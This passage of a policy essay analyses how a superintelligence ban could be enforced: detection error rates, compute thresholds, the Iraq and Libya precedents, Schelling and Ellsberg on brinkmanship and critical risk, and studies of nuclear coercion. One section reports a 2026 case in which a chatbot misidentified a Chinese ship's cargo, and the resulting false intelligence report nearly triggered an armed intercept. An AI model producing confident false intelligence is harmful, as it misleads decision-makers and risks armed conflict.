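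This avoids most of the commitment trap. Because the United States never said that it would use nuclear weapons against a violator, it can respond with other weapons without breaking a promise. In June 2025, the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its obligations, and ten days later American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites with conventional weapons. A false accusation also does less harm than it would under an automatic threat, because the accused state loses a promise but nobody is obliged to attack it. That loss is still serious, and the United States decides for itself who is complying.

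The reviews of 2018 and 2022 repeated the assurance. In 2018 the first Trump administration added that it might adjust the assurance as technologies for "non-nuclear strategic attack" developed and spread. That reservation could conceivably cover some military uses of AI, but it concerned attacks, and neither review made compliance with a ban on AI development a condition of the assurance. This assurance is a policy statement, which a later president can change.

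An enforcer could copy the 2010 formula and withhold its nuclear assurance from any state that builds superintelligence. For the United States, that would mean taking back an existing promise. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has no nuclear weapons, belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and is building some of the world's largest data centers. The existing formula protects it as long as it follows the nuclear rules, whatever it does with AI. Adding a condition about superintelligence would weaken one of the rewards for giving up nuclear weapons. It would also do nothing to deter Russia or China, which the assurance has never covered.

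## Detection and assurance: punishing violators and sparing the rest

The American nuclear assurance rewards compliance only if the United States can tell which states are complying. The same is true of any other threat used to enforce a ban, because a government that expects punishment whether or not it obeys gains nothing by obeying.

### Why a threat has to be conditional

Suppose a state gains B by violating the ban, and punishment would cost it K. Let d be the probability that the enforcer punishes the state if it violates the ban, and f the probability that the enforcer punishes it by mistake if it complies. A state that violates can expect B − d × K. A state that complies can expect −f × K. Complying is the better choice when the second amount is larger than the first, which rearranges to

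(d − f) × K > B.

Let B be 10 and K be 40. If d is 0.6 and f is 0.1, the left side is 20 and the state complies. If f rises to 0.4, the left side drops to 8 and the state does better by violating, even though the enforcer catches violators as often as before. If d and f are equal, no punishment is severe enough to make compliance worthwhile.

In theory, an enforcer with nuclear weapons could make up for poor detection by raising K. Suppose d is 5%, f is 4% and K is 2,000. The left side is again 20, so complying is still the better choice. But a state that complies now expects to lose 80 through mistaken punishment, eight times what it would have gained from violating the ban. It may obey for the moment, but it has a strong reason to seek protection from the enforcer, such as an alliance with a nuclear power or its own nuclear weapons.

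### False alarms at honest sites

Suppose an enforcer monitors 1,000 computing sites, and one of them is secretly breaking the ban. The monitoring system flags a guilty site 95% of the time and wrongly flags an innocent one 1% of the time. With 999 innocent sites, it would produce about ten false alarms and 0.95 true ones on average, so only about 9% of the alarms would be true. An enforcer that bombed every flagged site would destroy roughly ten innocent sites for each guilty one.

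The proportion of alarms that are real is so low because violations are rare. A successful ban makes violations even rarer, so a larger share of the alarms will be false, rising to all of them if everyone complies.

A second check greatly reduces the risk of punishing an innocent site. If the enforcer re-examines each flagged site using an independent method of the same accuracy, about 90% of the sites that fail both checks are guilty. However, the enforcer is slightly more likely to miss the real violator, since the two checks together catch it 90% of the time instead of 95%.

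Challenge inspections could provide this second check. Under the MIRI draft treaty, a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call, and in the meantime officials from another party may inspect the people and vehicles leaving it. A day is too short to remove thousands of chips unnoticed, though probably long enough to delete files. The draft allows at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. That would cover the eleven or so alarms in the example, but repeating the monitoring every month would produce about 130 a year.

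False alarms are also more likely for a country with many sites. A state with 100 honest sites has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. If one of its 100 sites is guilty, the chance of at least one alarm is 98%. An enforcer that punished the whole country after any alarm would therefore have a d of 98% and an f of 63%, and the punishment would have to be nearly three times as large as the gain from violating. Waiting for the second check would make the threat more effective, provided that the project didn't finish first. With d at about 90% and f at about 1%, a punishment slightly larger than the gain would be enough.

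### Missile silos, plutonium and data centers

Nuclear arms control began with objects that were unusually easy to monitor. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of their land-based intercontinental missile launchers, and each could count the other's silos by satellite. A silo takes months to build, cannot be moved and has no civilian use, so a country that builds one does so deliberately.

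Fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium used in bombs, is harder to track because reactors use some of it too. But inspectors can weigh, seal and film it. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month. Clever design can reduce the amount a bomb needs, but there is a physical minimum. Even so, states have hidden nuclear plants for years. An opposition group publicly exposed Iran's enrichment site at Natanz in 2002.

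Satellites can spot a large data center as easily as a missile silo, but they can't show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden system. Scher and colleagues still think verification is practical, because frontier AI needs thousands of specialized chips that few factories can make. They would also monitor the technical staff at the leading AI companies, whom they estimate at around 5,000, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and track where they work. They acknowledge that a small group of researchers using ordinary computers would be much easier to hide than a large data center.

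### Red lines that a rival can see

According to Abecassis, a red line is useful only if nobody can do the forbidden thing without crossing it, the other side can monitor it, and governments can state it clearly. He doubts that MAIM's red lines meet these conditions. Hendrycks had suggested drawing the line at a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which the MAIM paper calls an intelligence recursion because the AIs would be designing their own successors.

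Abecassis objects that this line comes very late. If automated research moved quickly, a rival might not have time to notice and respond. There is also no obvious moment when the line is crossed, because each new model speeds up AI researchers a little more than the last. A company can approach full automation without aiming at it, since a model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. Developers often find ways to make a model more capable after its main training is over. Even they can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign spy agency would have to judge all this from a distance.

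He also finds a circular argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper claims that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, which would then show whether sabotage is justified. But a state can't convincingly threaten to enforce a red line until it can monitor compliance, and on this account it can do so only after the threat has worked. It could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to AI, but the target would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

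Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, getting from recursion to superintelligence takes months or years, which would leave time to act. If that is wrong, states could use the same inspections to enforce earlier red lines. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have threatened a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without defining one, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Laws use vague words like "reasonable" and still restrain people. Where a red line is unclear, governments can clarify it by talking or, in the worst case, through early, limited sabotage.

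The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks. A government knows when its grid has failed, so the only uncertainty is how it will respond, but it may not know whether forbidden AI research has taken place. Vague laws work partly because a court hears the accused before imposing a penalty, whereas a missile strike comes without a hearing. Vagueness can make a would-be violator more cautious, but it also raises f, because a government that wants to comply can't be sure how.

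Abecassis would rather draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. A ban can do this more easily than MAIM, which is meant to leave most AI development alone. Under the MIRI draft, the enforcer assumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so it doesn't have to prove intent. But the rule also catches harmless projects. The draft allows exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, though owners would have to apply before starting their projects.

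### The observability problem

Jason Ross Arnold makes a broader case against MAIM in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), arguing that rivals can't see each other's progress well enough to know when to act. Chips, computing power and data centers are the easiest things to watch, but better algorithms can matter just as much and leave little to photograph. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations by releasing R1, a model it had developed for much less than American companies were spending.

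Arnold describes how a government could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and infer a rush to superintelligence, when China was preparing a national cloud computing service. They might also miss a new model design that put China far ahead. Progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, and the work is spread over many companies and sites. A government that fears missing a breakthrough may decide to attack on weak evidence, and its rival, expecting this, may attack first. Spying adds to the danger because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can usually also steal its methods.

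Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race rather than MAIM, since visibility would be just as poor without MAIM. This is a fair defense of MAIM as an alternative to an uncontrolled race, but it doesn't help an enforcer decide which building to strike.

Recent attempts to see inside AI companies suggest how hard the judgment would be. The evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the activity on which Hendrycks would draw a red line. Anthropic cooperated and gave METR access to internal evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations still had significant uncertainty. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,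 because it might help other developers move faster.

This conflict between openness and secrecy has arisen before in arms control. Daley draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the access needed to show compliance can also reveal weaknesses that an adversary could exploit later. Under a ban backed by strikes, an inspector who confirms that a data center is harmless also learns where its power and cooling come from, and that information could be used to target it.

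Companies may volunteer more information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to host outside evaluators and give them access like that of its own risk teams. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log all their computing work so that outsiders can check whether the companies have shifted computing away from making AI more capable. They think that basic logs would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

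That would be accurate enough to verify the slowdown in their example, where a company cuts capabilities research from 66% to 20% of its computing. It might not be accurate enough for a ban. If a company with 100,000 H100 chips could hide 6% of them, those 6,000 chips, running at 40% of their rated speed, could complete a training run of 10^24 operations, the MIRI draft's limit, in about five days.

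### How a compute threshold wears away

A compute threshold is the clearest red line proposed for AI, because it's a number. But as methods improve, developers can build an equally capable system with fewer operations, so a limit that is safe today may not be safe later. The MIRI draft assumes that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall threefold each year, a figure from research published in 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that they fall about sixfold.

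The table shows how many operations a developer would need to match a system that took 10^24 operations when the ban began.

| Years since the ban began | If the need falls threefold a year | If it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 7.7 × 10^20 |

Under the draft, training runs below 10^22 operations need no approval or monitoring. At the threefold rate, a developer could match the original system without any oversight after a little over four years, and at the sixfold rate, after about two and a half. Small collections of chips would become more dangerous too. Sixteen H100 chips, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. After two years of sixfold gains, the same chips could match the result in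 about 50 days.

Progress may also speed up or jump. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated that OpenAI's base models had improved about seven times faster at predicting text since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. That speedup can't be converted directly into a yearly saving in operations, but it is a reason to be wary of extrapolating from older trends. Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden breakthroughs. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. An enforcer might get little warning of another such advance.

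On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Someone replied that the statement covers only most of the year's models, so the most powerful may have used more.

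The figure of 10^26 operations is a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit and ten times the level at which the Sanders and Casar pause would begin, so it doesn't show that today's best systems would fit under the proposed limits. But in a little over four years at the threefold rate, or about two and a half at the sixfold rate, developers could use only 10^24 operations to match a model trained with 10^26. The mistaken public estimates are also a bad sign for enforcement, because outsiders misjudged the quantity that the red line would limit. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so restricting it would slow a violator even if the threshold needed frequent revision.

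The MIRI draft responds by banning research into more efficient methods, which should slow the erosion if states obey. It also allows the head of its technical body to lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lasts beyond 30 days only if the Executive Council approves it. Lowering the thresholds keeps the limit useful, but it could put a previously legal laboratory in violation overnight. An enforcer would have to give such laboratories time to stop before treating them as violators.

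OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Loss measures what a model has learned, so better algorithms wouldn't make a limit on it obsolete in the same way. Kaplan finds loss useful for research but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It leaves out whatever a model gains in its second stage of training, when it learns to solve problems and write code. Loss would also be difficult to use for enforcing a ban, because only someone with access to a model can measure it, and a violator is unlikely to grant access.

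### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The nuclear claim relied heavily on aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for uranium centrifuges, but Department of Energy experts thought they were probably for something else. The tubes turned out to be for rockets. Much of the evidence for mobile biological weapons laboratories came from an Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. The CIA didn't get to question him until 2004, and he later admitted that he had lied.

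UN inspectors provided a second check when they returned to Iraq in November 2002 and visited hundreds of sites. By March 2003, they had found no stockpiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had reported no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. Their own investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and never restarted its nuclear program. In 2005, a presidential commission said U.S. intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons.

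Iraq had made the error easier to make by deceiving inspectors for years and by destroying many of its weapons in secret without keeping good records, so it couldn't prove they were gone. When it told the truth in 2002, few American officials believed it. A state that had once hidden AI chips and later given them up could have the same trouble.

Curveball's case is also relevant to the MIRI draft, which offers asylum to people who report violations. Whistleblowers may be the best way to find a small secret project, but an offer of asylum also attracts people who make up violations. The draft protects only those who act in good faith and bring credible information, but Curveball's information also seemed credible until someone checked it properly.

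### The Chinese ship in 2026

AI can introduce errors of its own. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to intercept it. According to Schuler's (2026) summary of CNN's findings, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.

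Armed troops were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war." CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources, and CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

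This operation was close to what enforcing a ban would require, since the United States was about to use force against a nuclear-armed country's ship to stop a forbidden technology. The familiar format apparently made the report look like ordinary intelligence. Other analysts who repeated it without checking would have seemed to confirm it, so an enforcer can't treat matching reports as confirmation unless they rest on different evidence. The officials who caught the mistake had gone back to the original intelligence. An enforcer would almost certainly need AI to sift chip records and electricity use from thousands of sites, and would also need people with the time and authority to go back to the original evidence as those officials did.

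### The promise inside a threat

Accurate detection isn't enough if the enforcer might attack a state it knows is complying. Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* that "One more step and I shoot" can deter only if it carries an implied assurance, "And if you stop I won't." Without that assurance, the threatened state has no reason to stop.

The United States gave Iraq very little assurance. In 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that the UN should lift sanctions once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. A 1998 law made it American policy to support the removal of Saddam Hussein's government. On 17 March 2003, President George W. Bush gave Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave the country. By then even complete disarmament would not have satisfied him, so f in the formula had risen almost to d.

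Libya received a better offer. In December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Qaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programs. American aircraft flew out the most sensitive nuclear equipment the following month. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In 2011, Libyans rose against Qaddafi, and he sent his army to crush them. The UN Security Council authorized force to protect civilians, NATO aircraft bombed his forces for months, and rebels killed him in October.

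Other governments concluded that disarming had left Libya open to attack. Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry described the 2003 agreement as a trick to disarm Libya before invading it. After its nuclear test in January 2016, North Korea cited the fates of Hussein and Qaddafi. When John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for North Korean disarmament in 2018, North Korean officials reacted angrily.

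The history is less clear than this lesson. Libya was far from having a bomb in 2003, and much of its centrifuge equipment was still in crates, so it might not have had one by 2011 either. Qaddafi got several years of trade and diplomatic recognition in return for giving up the program. The bombing was a response to his conduct in a civil war, and nobody accused him of breaking the 2003 agreement. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, five years before the bombing, so it hardly needed Libya's example. But a government deciding whether to obey a ban will care less about the reason for a later attack than about whether the forbidden technology could have prevented it. That protection is part of B, the gain from violating.

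An enforcer of a ban on superintelligence could promise not to attack complying countries over AI. It could hardly promise never to attack them for any other reason, which is the promise Qaddafi would have needed. But the enforcer would have to give up the technology as well, whereas Libya disarmed while the countries that later bombed it kept their nuclear weapons. This reassures other countries only while the enforcer complies, so it has to let them inspect its data centers.

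### When enforcement could be a pretext

A government may also fear that an accusation of cheating is an excuse to weaken it. The United States has reasons unrelated to extinction to slow China's AI industry, and China has similar reasons to slow America's. Even an honest enforcer is likely to be less skeptical of evidence against a country it already wants to weaken. Some punishments would also enrich the enforcer. The MIRI draft allows a state to seize illegal chips, which could be worth billions of dollars.

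The draft contains several safeguards against this. A state that uses force under Article XII may not do so to gain territory, take resources, change a government or pursue wider military aims. As soon as security permits, it must publish a statement explaining its purpose, the activities and equipment it is attacking, and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop if the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended, or if the accused state verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips.

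The conditions for stopping are probably the most useful of these, because they put Schelling's promise in writing. Under the draft, a government could end an attack by giving up its chips, whereas Hussein could not have saved his government in March 2003 by surrendering equipment. The ban on regime change would also have ruled out the Iraq war as Bush described it.

The safeguards do less to stop a state that acts in bad faith. The attacker decides whether its own evidence is credible, and it could write a flawless statement about a site it wanted to destroy for other reasons. A government that thinks it has been wrongly attacked can demand an explanation within five days, but the United States and China could each block an Executive Council ruling against itself, just as each could block an inspection. India, for instance, would have no vote unless both countries admitted it to the Council,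 and might prefer to rely on its own nuclear weapons.

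## When the violator can retaliate with nuclear weapons

A government that distrusts the enforcer, or badly wants the banned technology, may answer the threat of a strike with a nuclear threat. If Russia were building a superintelligence, for example, it could announce that it would retaliate with nuclear weapons for any attack on its data centers. This threat has the same weakness as an enforcer's threat of nuclear punishment, since carrying it out would not restore the data center and would invite missiles in return. Even so, few governments would feel safe bombing Russia.

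### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling explained why a threat can be frightening even when nobody would choose to carry it out. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he imagined a hitchhiker who pulls a gun on a driver. The driver can't convincingly threaten to crash on purpose, since the crash would kill them both. But he can press the accelerator to the floor, and at that speed they may die whether he wants it or not. The hitchhiker can end the danger by throwing the gun out of the window. The threat works only because the danger grows gradually with speed. If the car were safe below 60 and certain to crash at 60, the hitchhiker would know that the driver would never go that fast.

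Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. It can be credible because the threatener doesn't fully control what happens. Between states, the chance comes from false alarms, accidents, officers who exceed their orders, and leaders who panic or misread one another. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to avoid a war but couldn't be sure of preventing one.

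Brinkmanship is the deliberate use of such risks. Schelling pictured the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper further down, where two people roped together may slip however careful they are. To raise the risk, a government has to do something dangerous, not just announce that the risk has gone up. In one of his examples, a European country with a small nuclear force wants the Soviet army out of Hungary. Soviet leaders would not believe a threat to attack them outright. But if the country sent a nuclear missile over Soviet territory every day, each with a device that might set it off at random, Soviet leaders would have to worry about where this would end. Schelling meant this as an analogy for less bizarre actions, not as advice.

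In a confrontation over a forbidden AI project, the enforcer might blockade the ports where chips arrive or fly armed aircraft close to the site. The violator might send its mobile missiles out of their bases or let field commanders launch them without further orders. Each move would raise the risk of a war that neither government had decided to start.

An enforcer would have to create the danger and keep it going until the violator complied. Schelling thought that running a 1% risk of enormous disaster every week was somewhat like inflicting 1% of the disaster every week. But if the violator expects to finish its project in 26 weeks, a weekly risk of 1% adds up to only about 23%, and a determined government might endure that risk until it finished. To bring the total to 70%, the enforcer would have to raise the weekly risk to about 4.5%, and it would face the same risk itself.

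Threatening to create a risk of war leaves more room for error than threatening certain war. Suppose the enforcer has misjudged the situation, and the violator's government can't stop one of its own laboratories in time. An enforcer that has threatened certain war must then fight or back down, whereas if it has created a one-in-twenty chance of war, both countries will probably survive the mistake.

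### Critical risk

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, proposed a measure of how much danger a government will accept before it gives in to a threat. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a lecture he gave in 1959, the victim of a threat can resist or comply, and the threatener can then punish or accept the result. The victim resists unless the perceived probability of punishment exceeds a threshold, which Ellsberg called the victim's critical risk. *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (1970) describes the coercer's problem as making the risk the victim perceives greater than its critical risk.

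The idea applies to both sides of a standoff. Suppose yielding would cost a government y, and nuclear war would cost it D. Let r be the chance that standing firm leads to war, and suppose the government expects its rival to yield otherwise. Standing firm then costs r × D on average, so the government stands firm as long as

r < y ÷ D.

If the enforcer of a ban on superintelligence yields, the project continues. Let p be the probability the enforcer assigns to the project killing all 8 billion people. Yielding then means p × 8 billion expected deaths. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 1 billion. If p is 10%, yielding means 0.8 billion expected deaths, and the critical risk is 80%. If p is 20%, yielding means 1.6 billion expected deaths, more than the war would cause, and the critical risk is 160%. Since no actual risk can exceed 100%, the enforcer would then strike even if it were certain of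 nuclear retaliation, as Yudkowsky claimed a determined coalition would.

These figures assume that a strike would certainly stop the project, and they depend heavily on what the enforcer thinks it would lose in a war. The last column below describes a government that counts only its own citizens and expects nuclear war to kill half of them.

| Enforcer's p | Critical risk if war kills 1 billion | If war kills 5 billion | If only its own citizens count |
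|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 1.6% | 2% |
| 10% | 80% | 16% | 20% |
| 20% | 160% | 32% | 40% |
| 50% | 400% | 80% | 100% |

The violator may be just as firm. Suppose Russian leaders believe that the United States and China have secretly kept their own projects, and that giving up Russia's project would leave Russia at their mercy forever. If they consider that outcome 90% as bad as nuclear war, their critical risk is 90%. It could be this high even if they were wrong about American and Chinese intentions and cared about their people's lives. A dictator who expected to lose power and perhaps be killed after a public retreat might have a critical risk close to 100%.

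When both sides are this firm, each is probably wrong to assume the other will yield, but they may take a long time to find out. Suppose both have a critical risk of 80%, and each week of the standoff carries a 5% risk of war. A government choosing between yielding now and yielding in a week should wait if it sees more than about a 1.3% chance that its rival will give in during that week. The next week it faces the same choice, and the risk it has already survived no longer affects the decision. Both governments could reason this way for months. If neither gave in, the chance of war within 20 weeks would be about 64%.

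*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) also applies critical risk to the decision to strike first, where it is the chance of being attacked above which a state would rather attack first than wait. Suppose the violator would lose 60 by striking first, 80 by being struck first, and nothing if there were peace. It would strike first if it put the chance of an enemy attack above 75%. If the enforcer moved in bombers that could destroy many of the violator's missiles on the ground, the violator might lose 120 by being struck first, and its critical risk would fall to 50%. Ellsberg made this objection to basing vulnerable American missiles in Europe, since they would have been useful in a first strike but unlikely to survive one. An enforcer that sent stealth bombers to threaten a data center might create the same problem, because the violator couldn't be sure what their target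 was.

### What neither side knows about the other

Each government knows only how much risk it would accept itself, and even a timid one has a reason to act tough. If each knew the other's critical risk, the one with the lower figure would usually give in at once, and there would be no crisis. The political scientist Robert Powell built mathematical models of crises in which each state keeps this information private. The two states take turns bargaining, and a state that doesn't give in can escalate, which raises the chance that events get out of control.

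Powell (1987) used one such model in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* to put resolve and critical risk on firmer foundations. He found inconsistencies in earlier work, much of which had concluded that the more resolute state would win. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988), he let both states be uncertain about each other. In this model, the more resolute state could lose, and greater resolve could make a state less likely to win. Reducing misperception could also make a crisis less stable.

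The more resolute side can lose if it misjudges its opponent. Suppose the enforcer would accept a 60% risk of war, while the violator would accept only 40%. If the enforcer wrongly believes that the violator will never give in, it may back down immediately. Correcting a mistake can also do harm. A violator might halt its project because it thinks the enforcer would accept a 90% risk of war. If its spies then discover that the true figure is 30%, it may restart the project and set off a crisis. Yudkowsky wanted the enforcing coalition to make its resolve clear well in advance, but this helps only if the coalition is as resolute as it wants to appear.

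In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), Powell added a trade-off that his earlier models had left out. Using more military force can improve a state's chances in the fighting, but it also raises the risk of nuclear war. He found that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. An enforcer that expected Russia to be very determined might therefore choose sabotage over bombing, even though sabotage is more likely to leave the project running.

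Military and industrial strength can matter in other ways too. Schram and Kenkel (2024), who study a broad class of these models called "contests of nerves", argue that outcomes depend on the adversaries' capabilities as well as their resolve. One of their examples is the Berlin airlift of 1948–49, when Soviet forces blockaded the city and Western governments supplied it by air instead of forcing a convoy through Soviet lines. An enforcer that controlled the supply of advanced chips might similarly be able to deprive a project of them gradually, and would have less need to outlast the violator in a test of nerves.

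*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025) models conventional wars that can turn nuclear by accident. Once a state takes that risk into account, it may need to spend more or less on conventional forces to deter an attack.

### Preventing a project and stopping one

Brinkmanship is harder for the side that wants something to change. An army that has burned its bridges can wait for the enemy to decide. To make the enemy retreat, Schelling wrote, it has to commit itself to moving forward, for instance by setting fire to the grass behind it when the wind is blowing toward the enemy. *Credible Commitments* explains the difference by noting that a deterrent threat can stand for years with no deadline, while anyone who wants a state to stop doing something must act first, set a deadline, and check that the state has complied. Using North Korea's nuclear program as an example, the paper says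 that other states could use either threats or promises to prevent the program or to end it, but that in practice threats work better for preventing it and promises for ending it.

A ban needs both deterrence and compellence, depending on what the violator has already done.

| Stage | What the enforcer wants | Kind of threat |
|---|---|---|
| No project exists | Nobody starts one | Deterrence |
| Projects are under way when the ban begins | Their owners stop | Compellence |
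| Projects have closed | Nobody restarts them | Deterrence |
| Inspectors find a secret project | The violator shuts it down | Compellence |
| The violator has finished a system | The violator turns it off and deletes every copy | Compellence, and probably the hardest kind |

A nuclear-armed violator has an advantage in the later stages. It is only trying to deter an attack, while the enforcer is trying to make it give up something it has. Nuclear weapons are widely thought to be better at protecting what a country has than at taking things from others. The violator may therefore have more leverage than the enforcer, even if their arsenals are the same size.

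A violator could also use its nuclear weapons to protect a gain it has already made. The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* describes how a nuclear power can seize territory, as Russia did in Ukraine, and rely on fear of nuclear war to discourage others from taking it back. *Threading the Needle* (2025) quotes Elbridge Colby, now a senior Pentagon official, who wrote in 2021 that if China seized Taiwan, it would count on Taiwan's friends finding the result too difficult, costly and risky to undo. A nuclear-armed government would be using the same method if it secretly finished a forbidden AI system and then announced it.

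The enforcer's position might improve as a ban ages. If the ban had been in force for twenty years, most governments would regard a new project as the disruption, and the enforcer would be defending the established order. Its position is likely to be weaker in the early years.

### What nuclear threats have achieved

In January 2013, the journal *International Organization* published two statistical studies that seemed to disagree about whether nuclear weapons help states get their way. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, found that nuclear weapons do not help states compel others. *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, repeats and extends the analysis. They examined 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states demanded a change from another and threatened force. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand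 and the challenger didn't have to use force.

By this measure, nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20% of the time and other challengers 32%. The gap was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for other influences, such as conventional strength and the importance of the issue. Having nuclear weapons when the target had none didn't help either. For example, US threats failed to make North Korea release the crew of the spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968 or Iran release the embassy hostages in 1979. Nuclear-armed challengers weren't noticeably bolder, since they mobilized troops or otherwise showed force in 78% of cases, compared with 74% for other challengers.

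Sechser and Fuhrmann offer three explanations. Nuclear weapons are useless for seizing most of the things states fight over. Using them would provoke a terrible diplomatic and political backlash. And the coercer's own survival is rarely at stake, so it rarely has enough reason to accept that backlash. The third explanation wouldn't apply to an enforcer that feared extinction. Such an enforcer would probably plan to destroy the data center with conventional bombs, so it wouldn't need nuclear weapons for the attack itself. The study is therefore good evidence that a nuclear arsenal doesn't make ordinary demands more persuasive, but it contains no case in which the coercer thought everyone might die if it gave in.

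The other study, Matthew Kroenig's "Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve", covers only the 20 crises he found between nuclear-armed states. He counted each state's result against each opponent separately, which gave 52 results. States with more warheads than their opponent won a little over half the time, and states with fewer won about one time in six. Kroenig's explanation is that the state with the larger arsenal would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it is willing to run greater risks. In terms of critical risk, its D is smaller, which makes its y ÷ D larger.

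The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Kroenig drew his crises from a general collection of international crises, and *Standoffs* objects that about 85% of the entries in that collection contain no coercive threat. For example, when Belgian paratroopers used American planes to rescue hostages in the Congo in 1964, the collection recorded a victory for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union, which had only denounced the operation. Kroenig's side replies that nuclear weapons influence every crisis between states that have them, whether or not anybody mentions them, so leaving out crises without explicit threats would miss much of their effect. The studies also differ in that Sechser and Fuhrmann compare nuclear powers with all other states, while Kroenig compares nuclear powers with one another.

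Success rates can mislead because stronger states may demand more. Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, gives the example of a strong state that demands 90% of whatever is in dispute and a weak one that demands 30%. If targets accept half of each state's demands, the two have the same success rate, although the strong state gains more. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of the 2017 book, adds that ambitious or threatened states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which may distort any comparison with other states. One of the reviewers, Kyle Beardsley, also questions whether some results depend on which state the researchers label the challenger. In 1962, Khrushchev challenged the United States by putting missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy challenged the Soviet Union by demanding their removal. Each side in a crisis over a ban could likewise call the other the challenger.

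In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser (2026) instead study only cases in which a state demanded a change and backed the demand with an open or implied nuclear threat. In an earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), they found just ten such threats since 1945.

| Year | Threatener and target | Demand | Successful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States to Japan | Surrender | Yes |
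| 1956 | Soviet Union to Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal region | No |
| 1958 | Soviet Union to the Western powers | Leave West Berlin | No |
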